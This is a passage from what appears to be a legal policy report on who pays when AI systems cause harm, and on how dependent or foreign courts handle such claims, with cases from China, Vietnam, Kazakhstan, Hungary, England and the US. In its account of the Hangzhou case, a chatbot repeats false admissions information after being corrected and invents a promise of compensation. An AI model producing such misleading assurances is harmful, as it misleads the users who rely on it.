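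Firms can sometimes avoid the penalties by obeying the government. The European Court of Human Rights found that the fines put considerable pressure on Google to censor YouTube and effectively compelled platforms to censor political speech for the state. The same pressure on an AI developer might change its chatbot's answers about the war without making its medical advice more accurate.

### Defamation claims over chatbot answers

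Chatbots sometimes make up damaging claims about real people. A man falsely described as a fraudster may lose his job, and he needs a remedy. But officials can use the same remedy to suppress true statements if judges are willing to rule them false.

Suppose a chatbot says, based on a newspaper's reports, that a minister's brother won a road contract without competition. The minister sues the developer instead of the newspaper. The newspaper has documents to support the story and a reputation to protect. The developer lacks that evidence and has little interest in defending one answer among billions, so its easiest response is to block all questions about the minister. Readers lose access to the story through the chatbot, and the journalists never get to defend it in court. The judge might also order the developer to reveal who had asked about the minister.

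In July 2025 an Ankara court applied Turkey's insult laws to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and blocked some of its content after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Some of the answers were vulgar, so courts elsewhere might also have objected to them. But Turkish law punishes insults to the president more severely than insults to other people, which gives a developer that wants to stay in the country a reason to make its chatbot especially careful when discussing him.

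The law can limit abuse by requiring claimants to prove that a statement was false and harmed them. In the YouTube cases, Russian courts checked neither. Legislators can also make a correction the normal remedy, and they can bar public bodies from suing for defamation, as English courts have done since 1993. But a minister can still sue as a private person, and a judge who wants to help the minister can find that the statement was false.

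### Telling enforcement from targeting

A large judgment against a foreign developer may be justified. Three questions help to distinguish enforcement from targeting.

| Question | Signs of ordinary enforcement | Signs of targeting | Google in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the claim? | People who were hurt, or a regulator that pursues similar firms too | State bodies or their allies, especially during a political dispute | The state regulator and mostly state-linked channels |
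| How does the court calculate the sum? | It starts from proven losses, and penalties stop when the firm complies | The sum has no connection to the loss or includes other companies' revenue | 100,000 roubles a day, doubling weekly, for a channel that earned 24,400 |
| Do domestic firms pay the same? | Similar harm leads to similar awards | Only foreign or disfavoured firms pay | Google argued that Russia targeted firms from "unfriendly" countries |

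None of these signs is enough on its own. A state hospital may have a good claim against the supplier of a faulty triage tool that harmed its patients. The court's calculation is more revealing, because anyone who reads the judgment can compare the award with the loss. A fine based on a whole group's revenue is not automatically suspicious, though. EU competition law allows such fines, but it defines which companies' revenue counts, and the courts explain why they include it. The Strasbourg judges criticised the Russian courts for failing to justify including the other companies' revenue.

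To compare how courts treat domestic and foreign firms, an assessor can list every known injury caused by similar AI systems, then check who sued, how long the case took and what the defendant paid. If a local firm's faulty tool injured 50 people and led to no awards, while a foreign firm's tool injured five and led to a record judgment, the courts are probably not basing their awards on the harm. If no domestic firm makes a comparable product, the assessor has to compare cases from another industry.

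General principles do little to prevent such judgments. When the court set the penalty in Tsargrad's case, Russia's civil code already required penalties for disobeying a court order to be just and proportionate. A fixed limit, such as twice the claimant's proven loss, would leave the judge less discretion, and so would a rule that penalties stop once the firm obeys. But a government that controls parliament as well as the courts can repeal a fixed limit when a company displeases it.

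## AI liability rules in countries with dependent courts

China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have all adopted rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. In China, the injured person usually has to prove that somebody was careless. In Vietnam, an organisation that uses a high-risk system has to pay for the harm even if it followed every rule. Under Kazakhstan's AI law, claimants must rely on a civil code written in the 1990s. In all three countries, those in power can influence judges' careers, so it matters how much discretion each rule gives the judge.

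### China's 24 articles

China has no general AI law. On 7 September 2026, its Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 articles on how judges should apply existing statutes to AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation, but carries significant authority in practice.

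Chinese civil law has three standards of liability. Ordinarily the claimant must prove the defendant's fault. For some kinds of harm a statute presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it, and for others liability is strict. Article 3 of the Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes, published in 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), makes ordinary fault the rule for AI unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how people were using the system, how autonomous and transparent it was, how serious and widespread the risks were, and what the developer did or could have done to prevent harm. The article does not rank these factors, so a judge could use them to justify very different results. 人民日报's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》平衡保护个人信息权益与人工智能产业发展* (2026), a report in the Communist Party's main newspaper, attributes the rule to concern that heavy liability at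 an early stage could discourage innovation.

Defective products fall under a stricter standard. 法治日报's *规则转译* (2026), a commentary by the law professor Sun Haoliang, places self-driving cars under product liability because they can directly injure people, and chatbots under the fault rule because they mainly produce information. The hospital triage tool is hard to place because it produces only a ranking, but a patient may have a heart attack at home as a result. If a court treats the tool as a product, the woman has to show that it was defective. If the court treats it as an information service, she also has to show that the developer was careless.

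Article 7 covers chatbots that make false statements about people or reveal private information. The provider must pay if it does not act promptly after the victim sends a notice with initial evidence and their real identity. A user who deliberately prompts a chatbot to produce such content is also liable. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that Si Yanli, an official at the court, defended this approach, arguing that providers cannot foresee what users will type or check every answer.

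Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer on 1 March that a job applicant has a conviction for fraud. The applicant loses the job, discovers why on 10 March and notifies the provider, which blocks the answer the next day. Under Article 7 the provider would probably owe nothing, although the damage was complete before the applicant knew about it. The court borrowed the rule from the one for websites that host other people's posts, even though the provider's own model generated the false statement. The drafters considered this difference less important than the similarities, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court's newspaper, 人民法院报.

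The notice rule also helps officials who want to suppress true statements, because a provider that blocks the answer avoids liability.

A court can order the user and the AI provider to stop the spread of a sexual deepfake before any trial if someone can show that it will do irreparable harm, as 刘 (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. According to the same article, a copyright holder must first show that the AI system produced the disputed work and that the work closely resembles the original. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how the model works, because outsiders cannot get it. An injured patient has the same difficulty getting evidence, but the opinion shifts the burden in this way only for copyright.

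### When a car hands back control

Many Chinese cars have assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver watches the road. Some of these systems have switched off about a second before a crash, leaving the driver legally in charge of a car that could no longer stop in time. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which is meant to set a standard for other courts. It held that drivers remain responsible even if they leave the driver's seat with the system on (Caixin, *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems*, 2026).

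That was a criminal case, whereas the September opinion covers compensation. A victim can now claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car and the driver's carelessness together caused the crash. Manufacturers can also be liable for misleading buyers about how much the car can do by itself. 刘 (2026) adds in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* that courts may order whoever holds the car's driving records to hand over complete and genuine copies. A draft revision of the traffic law, which legislators first considered in August, would also make manufacturers responsible for traffic offences that a car commits while driving itself.

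These records may decide an injured cyclist's case because they show when the system switched off, whether it warned the driver and whether it had detected the bicycle. But the court does not have to order their release, so a judge who wants to protect the city's carmaker can refuse and then find that the cyclist has not proved a defect. Such refusals probably happen, since Liu and colleagues found that Chinese judges granted outsiders' requests about evidence more often after local governments lost control of court budgets. A stronger rule would presume a defect whenever the manufacturer fails to produce the records.

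### The Hangzhou chatbot case

In 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and repeated the error after he corrected it. It also generated a statement that he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed his claim and neither side appealed. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (宋 and 王, 2026) describes the reasoning, which the court summarised on 29 December 2025.

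The court first held that the offer of compensation did not bind the company. It reasoned that an AI system has no legal personality, that the chatbot was not acting as the company's agent, and that a user could not reasonably rely on such a statement from a chatbot whose answers are inherently uncertain. A Canadian tribunal did hold Air Canada to a discount its chatbot had described, but that chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares, so a customer had more reason to believe it.

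The court then decided that the chatbot was a service rather than a product, because its output has no stable quality that anyone could inspect against a standard. The fault rule therefore applied. The court added that strict liability would overburden providers and hold back innovation.

To decide whether the company was at fault, the court considered three duties:

- Providers must screen strictly for illegal content, but they do not have to guarantee that every answer is accurate.
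- They must warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, and give stronger warnings when a question involves someone's safety or property.
- They must use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry. Services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship have to meet a higher standard.

The court found no fault on the part of the company, which had displayed warnings in several places, used several layers of safeguards and completed the security assessment and registration that the state requires.

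The man had not shown any actual loss either, so he would probably have lost even under strict liability. The fault test could make a difference to the woman in the triage case, who lost her health and income. Her lawyer could use the higher standard for health care. 宋 and 王 consider it an open question what precautions courts would require if a chatbot's false answer led to a death, especially of a child or another vulnerable user.

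### Sound law or industrial policy?

In March 2026 Zhang Jun, the president of the Supreme People's Court, told the national legislature that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation". *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) notes that the court's report described an unnamed case in which an error by a generative AI service was not an infringement because the developer had been diligent and the plaintiff had suffered no harm. This description fits the Hangzhou case.

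The ruling is easy to defend on legal grounds. China's Civil Code makes fault the default basis for liability, and courts in other countries would probably also have rejected a claim over a wrong address that caused the claimant no loss. American courts have often declined to treat software as a product. Other countries have favoured industry too. The legal historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that nineteenth-century American judges developed negligence law partly to spare new industries the cost of the harm they caused. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, negligence also works better than strict liability where firms put pressure on courts.

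Chinese courts sometimes rule against AI companies. 人民法院报 reports that one provider was held liable after its system invented a criminal charge against someone. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes cases in which courts held AI platforms liable because users could train models to copy the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The opinion also allows punitive damages when sellers use fake AI celebrities to defraud customers. Members of the committee that approved it wanted judges to restrain AI developers' pursuit of profit.

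China's Supreme People's Court is open about its interest in the AI industry's growth. Article 2 of its opinion calls for an environment that encourages exploration and tolerates failure, and the court presents the opinion as a way to carry out the Party's decisions on AI. The court's annual report, 最高人民法院 (2026), commits judges to the Party's absolute leadership. According to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), developers who publish code free of charge and explain its risks may escape liability altogether.

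The rulings are therefore probably both sound law and industrial policy. In small claims the two lead to the same result, so these cases don't show much about which matters more to the judges. Law and policy would conflict if a developer with the government's support skipped an obvious safety test and many patients died. Sound law would then require finding the developer careless, although the court's president had praised judges for leaving room for mistakes. A judge who did not want to do that could use the flexible factors in Article 3 to write a respectable judgment for the developer.

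Judges are probably following policy if they rule against a little-known start-up for skipping a test but not against a national champion that skipped the same test. Researchers could look for such differences by comparing judgments on similar harm, but they would need the full texts. The Hangzhou court had published only a summary when 宋 and 王 wrote about the case in January 2026.

### Vietnam makes the deployer pay

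Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Article 29 requires anyone who breaks the law and causes damage to pay compensation under the ordinary civil rules (National Assembly of Vietnam, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025)). If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the injured person. The deployer can then ask the developer or the provider (the firm that sells the system under its own name) to reimburse it, but only if they have agreed to this.

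The deployer does not have to pay if the injured person intentionally caused all of the damage. It is also exempt in emergencies and cases of force majeure, meaning events beyond anyone's control, unless another law provides otherwise. If a hacker takes over the system, the hacker is liable, together with any deployer or provider whose fault made the takeover possible.

This rule is simpler for the woman with the heart attack than the Chinese one. She sues the hospital that sent her home and does not have to examine how the developer trained the tool. A judge cannot protect the hospital by finding that it was careful. The two sides can still dispute whether the tool caused her injury and whether it was high-risk. The law defines high-risk systems as those that can do significant damage to life, health or other important interests, which should cover a triage tool. But providers classify their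 own systems, and a hospital could cite a low classification in court.

The rule gives developers less reason to be careful. Conventus Law notes that a developer pays only if it was at fault, a contract requires it or there is some other legal basis. Suppose the woman has lost €500,000 and the private clinic that used the tool has only €200,000. After the clinic pays everything it has, she is still €300,000 short. Unless she can prove fault, the developer pays nothing, even if it is worth billions. Under the American AI LEAD Act, by contrast, the clinic would pay only if the developer was insolvent or out of reach.

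Contracts can pass some of this cost back to developers. A large hospital chain can refuse to buy a tool unless the developer promises to cover any claims, so a developer whose tool often hurts people would pay without appearing in court. A small clinic usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. The arrangement also depends on deployers paying claims in the first place. The state owns most Vietnamese hospitals, and if judges protect them from patients' claims, the hospitals have little reason to demand such promises from developers.

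A patient may also struggle to find out what went wrong. People affected by a high-risk system can get a general description of how it works, but providers don't have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or trade secrets. Inspectors can demand logs and training data, and their conclusions must be published as the law prescribes. A patient's best evidence may therefore be an inspector's report, but she will have one only if the ministry decides to investigate.

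The law does not apply to AI used exclusively for defence or security, so Article 29 may not cover a man whom the police wrongly arrest because of a face recognition match.

Article 29 has been in force for only nine months, so the courts are unlikely to have decided many cases under it, if any. Organisations that were already using AI systems have until March 2027 to meet the law's requirements, or until September 2027 if they are hospitals, schools or banks. It is unclear whether this delay covers the duty to compensate. A patient injured in 2026 could argue that it does not, because paying for harm does not require adapting a system to new rules. The hospital could reply that it did not yet have to follow the law she is relying on.

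### Kazakhstan refers claims to the Civil Code

Kazakhstan's AI law, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed in November 2025, has much less on compensation. Under Article 24, claimants recover damages through the procedure in the Civil Code (Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Article 8 makes everyone involved in creating or operating an AI system responsible according to their role, but it does not specify how to divide damages between, for example, a developer and a hospital.

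Judges have to fit AI into older legal categories. The Civil Code generally presumes that whoever caused harm was at fault unless they prove otherwise. It imposes stricter liability for defective goods and services and for especially dangerous activities, such as driving vehicles or using high-voltage electricity. If a court treats an AI triage tool as a defective product, the injured person can win regardless of fault. Under the general rule, the developer can avoid liability by showing that it tested the tool properly. Lawmakers have left this choice to judges, most of whom the president appoints, and a judge could choose the rule that helps or hurts a particular defendant.

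The law is also unclear about who may ask for an explanation. It lets users request the reasons for a result that affects them and information about the data behind it. It defines a user as someone who uses the system to perform a task, which describes the nurse better than the patient. But another article refers to users about whom the system makes decisions, so lawmakers may have meant to include patients. A hospital can cite the definition to refuse a patient's request, and the user agreement may limit the right further.

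Article 24 of Kazakhstan's AI law is less than a year old, so a serious injury claim that began after the law took effect would probably still be in progress. Even a final judgment under the Civil Code might not mention the AI law. Past Kazakh rulings on defective goods and medical injuries are the best guide to how courts will treat a triage tool. An assessor could ask local lawyers how often patients win against state hospitals and how judges choose which rules to apply.

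### Hungary and the EU Court of Justice

A court outside the country can rule against changes to its judiciary, as happened in Hungary. In 2012 Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which pushed out about a tenth of them. The head of a new national office, whom parliament elects, also gained wide power over judicial appointments. The EU Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that year that the sudden change in retirement age was unlawful discrimination, but many of the judges never returned to their old positions.

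Hungary must also apply the EU's revised product liability directive to new products. The woman would have to show that the triage tool was defective and caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the tool was defective if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that her version is likely.

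| Country | What she has to prove | A finding that could defeat her claim |
|---|---|---|
| China | The tool caused her injury and, unless it counts as a product, the defendant was at fault | The developer's precautions were reasonable for a new technology |
| Vietnam | The tool was high-risk and caused her injury | The tool was not high-risk |
| Kazakhstan | The tool caused her injury | The defendant was not at fault, and no stricter rule applies |
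| Hungary | The tool was defective and caused her injury, with help from presumptions | The nurse's own judgement caused the injury |

In the first three countries, only domestic judges can correct a wrong reading of the law. A Hungarian judge who is unsure what the directive means can refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed generally must. Hungarian ministers have no power over the careers of the EU judges. If a Hungarian court referred a developer's claim that it can withhold its test results as trade secrets, the EU judges would decide how far the directive allows this. Their answer would bind the Hungarian court and guide courts throughout the EU.

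Hungarian authorities have tried to discourage judges from referring questions to the EU Court of Justice. In 2019 Csaba Vasvári, a judge in Budapest, asked the Court about judicial independence in Hungary, among other things. Hungary's supreme court declared his request unlawful, and his superior began disciplinary proceedings against him, which were later withdrawn. In November 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a national supreme court may not declare such a request unlawful, that lower judges must ignore such a decision, and that they may not be disciplined for making a request. The case may still have deterred other judges from referring questions.

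The EU can also withhold money from member states that interfere with their courts. It withheld billions of euros from Hungary, partly over judicial independence. In 2023 the Hungarian parliament gave a council elected by judges more power over appointments and removed the supreme court's power to review lower judges' questions to the EU court. The European Commission then released about €10.2 billion. The European Parliament sued the Commission in 2024, arguing that Hungary had not done enough to qualify for the money. A government assessing Hungary's courts should therefore check how judges have been appointed and promoted since the reform, and not rely on the events of 2012 or 2019.

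The EU Court of Justice has limits that no reform in Hungary can remove. The woman cannot take her claim there herself, because only a judge can refer a question, and an answer takes about a year and a half. The EU judges interpret the law but do not decide what happened in the hospital. A Hungarian judge who wants to help the developer can therefore accept their whole interpretation of the directive and still find that the nurse would have sent the woman home anyway.

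## Taking the claim to a foreign court

A patient who distrusts her own country's judges can try to sue the developer in the country where it is based. Suppose a Californian company built the triage tool, and the woman who had the heart attack lives in a country whose health ministry directs the judges. The ministry has no power over a judge in California, and the developer's money is there. But she has to show that the Californian court has jurisdiction over the developer and that the case does not belong in her own country, then prove her claim under whichever law applies. She also needs funding and evidence, which may be spread across two countries.

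Suing in a foreign court rarely works against a state hospital, because states are generally immune from suit in each other's courts. An injured patient can usually sue only the developer, which will probably blame the hospital.

### Power over the developer

Jurisdiction is a court's power to decide a case against a particular defendant. People can sue an American company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, wherever in the world the harm happened. EU law has a similar rule for companies based in a member state. Jurisdiction is therefore usually easy to establish in a claim against the developer itself.

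Suing a parent company in its home country is harder when a subsidiary caused the harm. In *Vedanta v Lungowe*, 1,826 Zambian villagers sued in England over a copper mine that they blamed for polluting their water and land. The mine was run by a Zambian subsidiary of Vedanta, which was based in England. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held that a parent is not responsible for harm merely because it owns the subsidiary that caused it, but may be if it takes part in running the harmful operations. Vedanta had published statements about its control of environmental standards at its mines, and these were enough to make the claim arguable. The villagers could then add the Zambian company to the same case. An AI developer would find it harder to argue that only its local sales subsidiary was responsible, because the developer usually trains and tests the tool itself.

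Developers that give their models away are harder to sue. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but it is unsettled whether the American company owes the patient anything.

### Why judges send cases back

Under a doctrine called forum non conveniens, a court with jurisdiction may decline a case because it should be heard in another country. An American judge first asks whether the other country has an adequate court. The judge then considers where the witnesses and documents are, which country has the stronger interest in the dispute, and how much foreign law the court would have to apply. Since the Supreme Court decided *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* in 1981, a foreigner's choice of an American court has counted for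 less than an American's, and the prospect of smaller damages abroad is rarely a reason to keep the case.

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and victims sued the parent in the United States. India's government told the judge in New York, John Keenan, that its own courts were too slow and poorly equipped for such a large case. In 1986 he sent the case to India anyway, on condition that Union Carbide accepted the Indian courts' jurisdiction and did not argue that the claims were too late. India sought $3.3 billion there and settled in 1989 for $470 million. India eventually recognised more than half a million victims, so the settlement averaged less than $1,000 each. In 2023 India's Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement.

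In the Bhopal case, India argued that its courts lacked capacity, not independence, but American judges are also reluctant to call foreign courts corrupt. In 2002 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of a pollution claim against Texaco so that it could be heard in Ecuador. Chevron, which had bought Texaco, later attacked the Ecuadorian judgment against it as fraudulent.

English judges ask whether a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable and, if so, whether the claimant would be denied substantial justice there. In Vedanta's case the Supreme Court decided that Zambia was the proper place for the trial, partly because Vedanta had agreed to be sued there. It still let the villagers continue in England because they could not get substantial justice in Zambia. They were extremely poor, Zambian lawyers could not work for a fee that depended on winning, and no local legal team had the experience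 and resources for such a large case. The court did not criticise the independence or competence of Zambia's judges. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

A claimant who says that her country's judges are not independent needs strong evidence. The leading decision is a 2011 ruling by the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from the Isle of Man and other territories, in a dispute over a Kyrgyz telephone company. It held that judges may examine whether another country's courts are corrupt, but only on cogent evidence of a real risk of injustice. It found such evidence and kept the case in the Isle of Man. A low score in the World Justice Project's index would probably not be enough. A list of similar claims showing that cases against one hospital chain always stall would be more convincing, but it would have to come from local lawyers, whom the government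 could punish for helping.

Developers based in the EU have fewer grounds for objecting to a claim in their home courts. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that national courts may not use forum non conveniens to turn away a claim against a defendant based in their own country, though they can pause the claim if a case is already under way elsewhere. English courts stopped following this rule after Britain left the EU, so a developer based in London can ask a judge to send the case back.

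### The Mariana dam

A claim in London over a Brazilian dam shows what happens after a foreign court accepts jurisdiction. The Fundão dam, near Mariana in southeastern Brazil, collapsed on 5 November 2015. It released more than 40 million cubic metres of mining waste, which killed 19 people and travelled over 600 kilometres down the Doce River to the Atlantic. A joint venture between Vale, a Brazilian mining company, and a subsidiary of the Anglo-Australian company BHP owned the dam. More than 600,000 people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP in England, according to the Court of Appeal in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2026). Jurisdiction rested on BHP's UK stock exchange listing at the time. A judge struck out the claims in 2020, on grounds that included forum non conveniens, and the Court of Appeal restored them in 2022.

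Both sides in the BHP case agreed that Brazilian law applied, according to Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*. In November 2025 the trial judge, Finola O'Farrell, found BHP strictly liable as a polluter under Brazilian environmental law and at fault under Brazil's Civil Code. On 6 May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to challenge these findings. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact that experts must prove, and appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact.

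European courts normally apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, and American courts often do the same. A foreign court would therefore usually judge the claim of the woman in the triage case under the same law as a court at home. If she lives in Vietnam, where the AI law puts no-fault liability on the hospital, she would have to prove the developer's fault even if she sued in California. A government that wants its citizens to be able to sue developers abroad should make developers liable in its own law, even if it does not trust its own judges to apply that law.

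Evidence is often easier to get abroad. At the BHP trial, the claimants' lawyers could question seven factual witnesses called by BHP, while the claimants called none. American courts go further and can order a developer to hand over internal emails and test results before trial. They can also order someone in the United States to produce evidence for a case in another country. The woman could therefore sue at home and ask a Californian court for the test results. Her own judge might ignore them, but would have to do so in public. The hospital's records may be harder to get. China, for example, requires organisations to get official approval before giving foreign courts data stored in China.

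Such a case is very expensive. By January 2026 the claimants' side had spent about £189 million, and the two sides together more than £300 million, according to Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2026). The claimants' spending comes to about £300 each, which is affordable only because there are so many of them. Global Legal Post's *Big win for Pogust Goodhead as UK’s High Court rules BHP liable* reports that Gramercy, an investment manager, backed the case. Such investors expect a share of the award.

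Suppose the triage tool injured 1,000 people who each lost €50,000, and a foreign lawsuit would cost €8 million with a 40 per cent chance of winning. An investor funding the lawsuit would need at least €20 million from a win to break even on average. The award would be €50 million, leaving up to €30,000 for each patient. With 100 patients, the whole award would be only €5 million, so no investor would fund the case.

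Claimants can also lose control of a case that others pay for. In September 2026 a committee representing the Mariana claimants tried to replace their law firm, PGMBM, with a rival that former members of the firm had set up. Two litigation funders are backing opposing sides (de Paoli and Trivedi (2026), *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*). The High Court ruled in October that only the clients themselves could end their contract with PGMBM, and the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear the committee's challenge (Rose (2026), *Fight for control of Mariana Dam litigation heads to Court of Appeal*). BHP complains that the dispute has disrupted preparations for the damages trial (Law360, *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says*).

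The damages trial should run from April 2027 to March 2028, by which time the claimants will have waited more than twelve years. Their lawyers value the claim at about £36 billion (Law Gazette, 2025), but the court has not yet decided what anyone is owed. BHP says that more than 610,000 people in Brazil have received about $6.3 billion in compensation and aid, or roughly $10,000 each. About 240,000 of them were claimants in the English case and signed away related claims. The London lawyers now represent about 442,000 people, according to *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (Parreiras, 2026).

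### Cisco and surveillance in China

A suit in a company's home country can also fail because the law there gives foreigners no claim. Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the American technology company Cisco in California. They alleged that it had designed a surveillance system to help the Chinese authorities find and arrest them, and that the police then tortured many of them. A district court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived it in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

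The claimants relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims over violations of international law. In 2004 the Supreme Court said that judges could, in rare cases, recognise new types of claim under the statute. Six justices have now ruled that they cannot. They reasoned that only Congress should create rights to sue, and that such cases interfere with foreign policy, since even a claim against an American company generally requires a court to judge what a foreign government did. A 1991 law lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, but eight of the nine justices agreed that it does not cover companies or executives accused of helping the torturer.

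Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented from both rulings, wrote that the court had shut out virtually every future claimant under the 1789 statute. David Scheffer, who joined a brief supporting the claimants, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the decision rules out any effective examination of Cisco's conduct under federal law. The statute had rarely led to final judgments, but the majority acknowledged that many claimants had obtained large settlements, which companies now have much less reason to offer.

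The ruling does not affect a patient who sues over a defective triage tool, because ordinary tort claims come from state law. It matters most to people harmed by a foreign government's use of AI, such as a man the police detain after a face recognition match. He could bring an ordinary tort claim against the American supplier, but the judge might well apply the law of the country that detained him, and the detention may have been legal there. His own courts are unlikely to help him, and the government that bought the system is immune from suit abroad. Congress could give people like him a right to sue.

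### Meta in Kenya

Some claimants sue in a third country, where neither they nor the company are based. In December 2022 two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, and a Kenyan human rights group, the Katiba Institute, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya. They allege that Facebook spread hateful posts during the civil war in northern Ethiopia and was too slow to remove them. Fisseha, then a researcher for Amnesty International, received death threats on Facebook after he wrote about violence by all sides. The claimants want Meta to change how it promotes and moderates posts and to set up a fund for victims. allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* puts the fund at $2.4 billion, while Nothias (2026), in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, puts it at 1.6 billion.

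The court could find no address for Meta in Kenya, so in April 2023 it let the claimants deliver the papers in California. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi ruled that they did, because the people who moderated the posts worked in Kenya (Capital FM's *Kenya’s High Court affirms jurisdiction over Meta violations in Ethiopia* (2025)). He sent the case to the chief justice to appoint a panel of judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal (Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025)). By March 2026 the case was clear to go to trial, according to Nothias, but no court had decided whether Meta was responsible for any of the harm.

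Two cases that the moderators themselves brought over their pay, working conditions and dismissal have also moved slowly. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected Meta's objections in September 2024. A judge was due to rule on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026).

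Justice Mugambi's reasoning could matter for AI companies, which also use contractors in poorer countries to label data and check models' answers. If that work contributed to the harm, victims might be able to sue where the contractors worked. But a company can move the work. Meta decided in January 2023 to close the Kenyan moderation centre, eight months after the first moderator sued.

Kenya's courts have problems of their own, but Ethiopia's government does not control them. If the Ethiopian plaintiffs win, they will have difficulty collecting the judgment, because most of Meta's assets are in the United States.

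### Enforcing a local judgment abroad

A claimant who wins at home, or in a third country, can ask a court where the developer has assets to enforce the judgment. That court checks whether the judgment is final, whether the original court had jurisdiction over the developer, and whether the proceedings were fair. It does not normally retry the case.

California and many other American states have adopted versions of the same model law on foreign judgments. Under it, judges must refuse to enforce a judgment if the foreign country's judicial system does not provide impartial tribunals. They may also refuse if they seriously doubt the integrity of the particular court. So even if the woman in the triage case won in a court that was not independent, a California judge might refuse to enforce the judgment for that reason.

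American judges do not always apply this rule strictly. In 2021 a New York judge refused to enforce a Chinese judgment in a business dispute, citing US State Department reports that China's courts were not independent. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year, partly because the reports mainly concerned politically sensitive cases. A patient with an ordinary claim against an ordinary company could also argue that such reports have little bearing on the case.

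English judges traditionally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or agreed to its court's jurisdiction. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), American asbestos victims who had won in Texas could not collect from an English company, because selling asbestos through other companies in the United States did not make it present there. A developer that sells a triage tool over the internet and ignores the patient's lawsuit could rely on the same rule.

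The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, in force since September 2023, is meant to make enforcement of judgments abroad more predictable. Its members include the EU and the United Kingdom. If a judgment from one member country meets one of the convention's grounds of jurisdiction, courts in other member countries must enforce it without reviewing the merits, unless an exception such as fraud or unfair proceedings applies.

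| Judgment in the claimant's country | Would the convention help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient wins against a developer whose local branch supplied the tool | Probably | The claim arose from the branch's work |
| A patient wins against a developer that built and tested the tool abroad and sold it online | Probably not, unless the developer defended the case without contesting jurisdiction | For injuries, the act that directly caused the harm must have happened in the country that gave the judgment |
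| A man wins damages because a chatbot called him a fraudster | No | The convention excludes defamation |
| A regulator wins a fine against a developer | No | The convention excludes administrative matters |
| A television channel wins a penalty that doubles every week | Other courts can refuse to enforce the penalty | They need not enforce awards that go beyond compensating actual loss |

Many AI injuries fall in the second row. The patient could argue that the harmful act was the tool's ranking, which happened in her hospital. The developer would reply that any carelessness happened in California.

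The convention also does not cover assets in the United States, which has signed but not ratified it, or in China, which is not a member. A reciprocal-enforcement treaty of the kind Weil suggests could fill both gaps by binding the United States and giving courts jurisdiction over any developer that knowingly sold its tool in their country. The treaty would need limits, or American courts would have to help collect awards like Russia's against Google. Limiting it to proven losses from personal injury would exclude most political judgments.

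Few governments would sign a treaty to enforce each other's judgments with a country whose judges take orders. Even under the Hague convention, a member can decline treaty relations with a particular country that joins later. Reciprocal enforcement would therefore help most where courts are reasonably independent but foreign companies supply the AI.

### The objections

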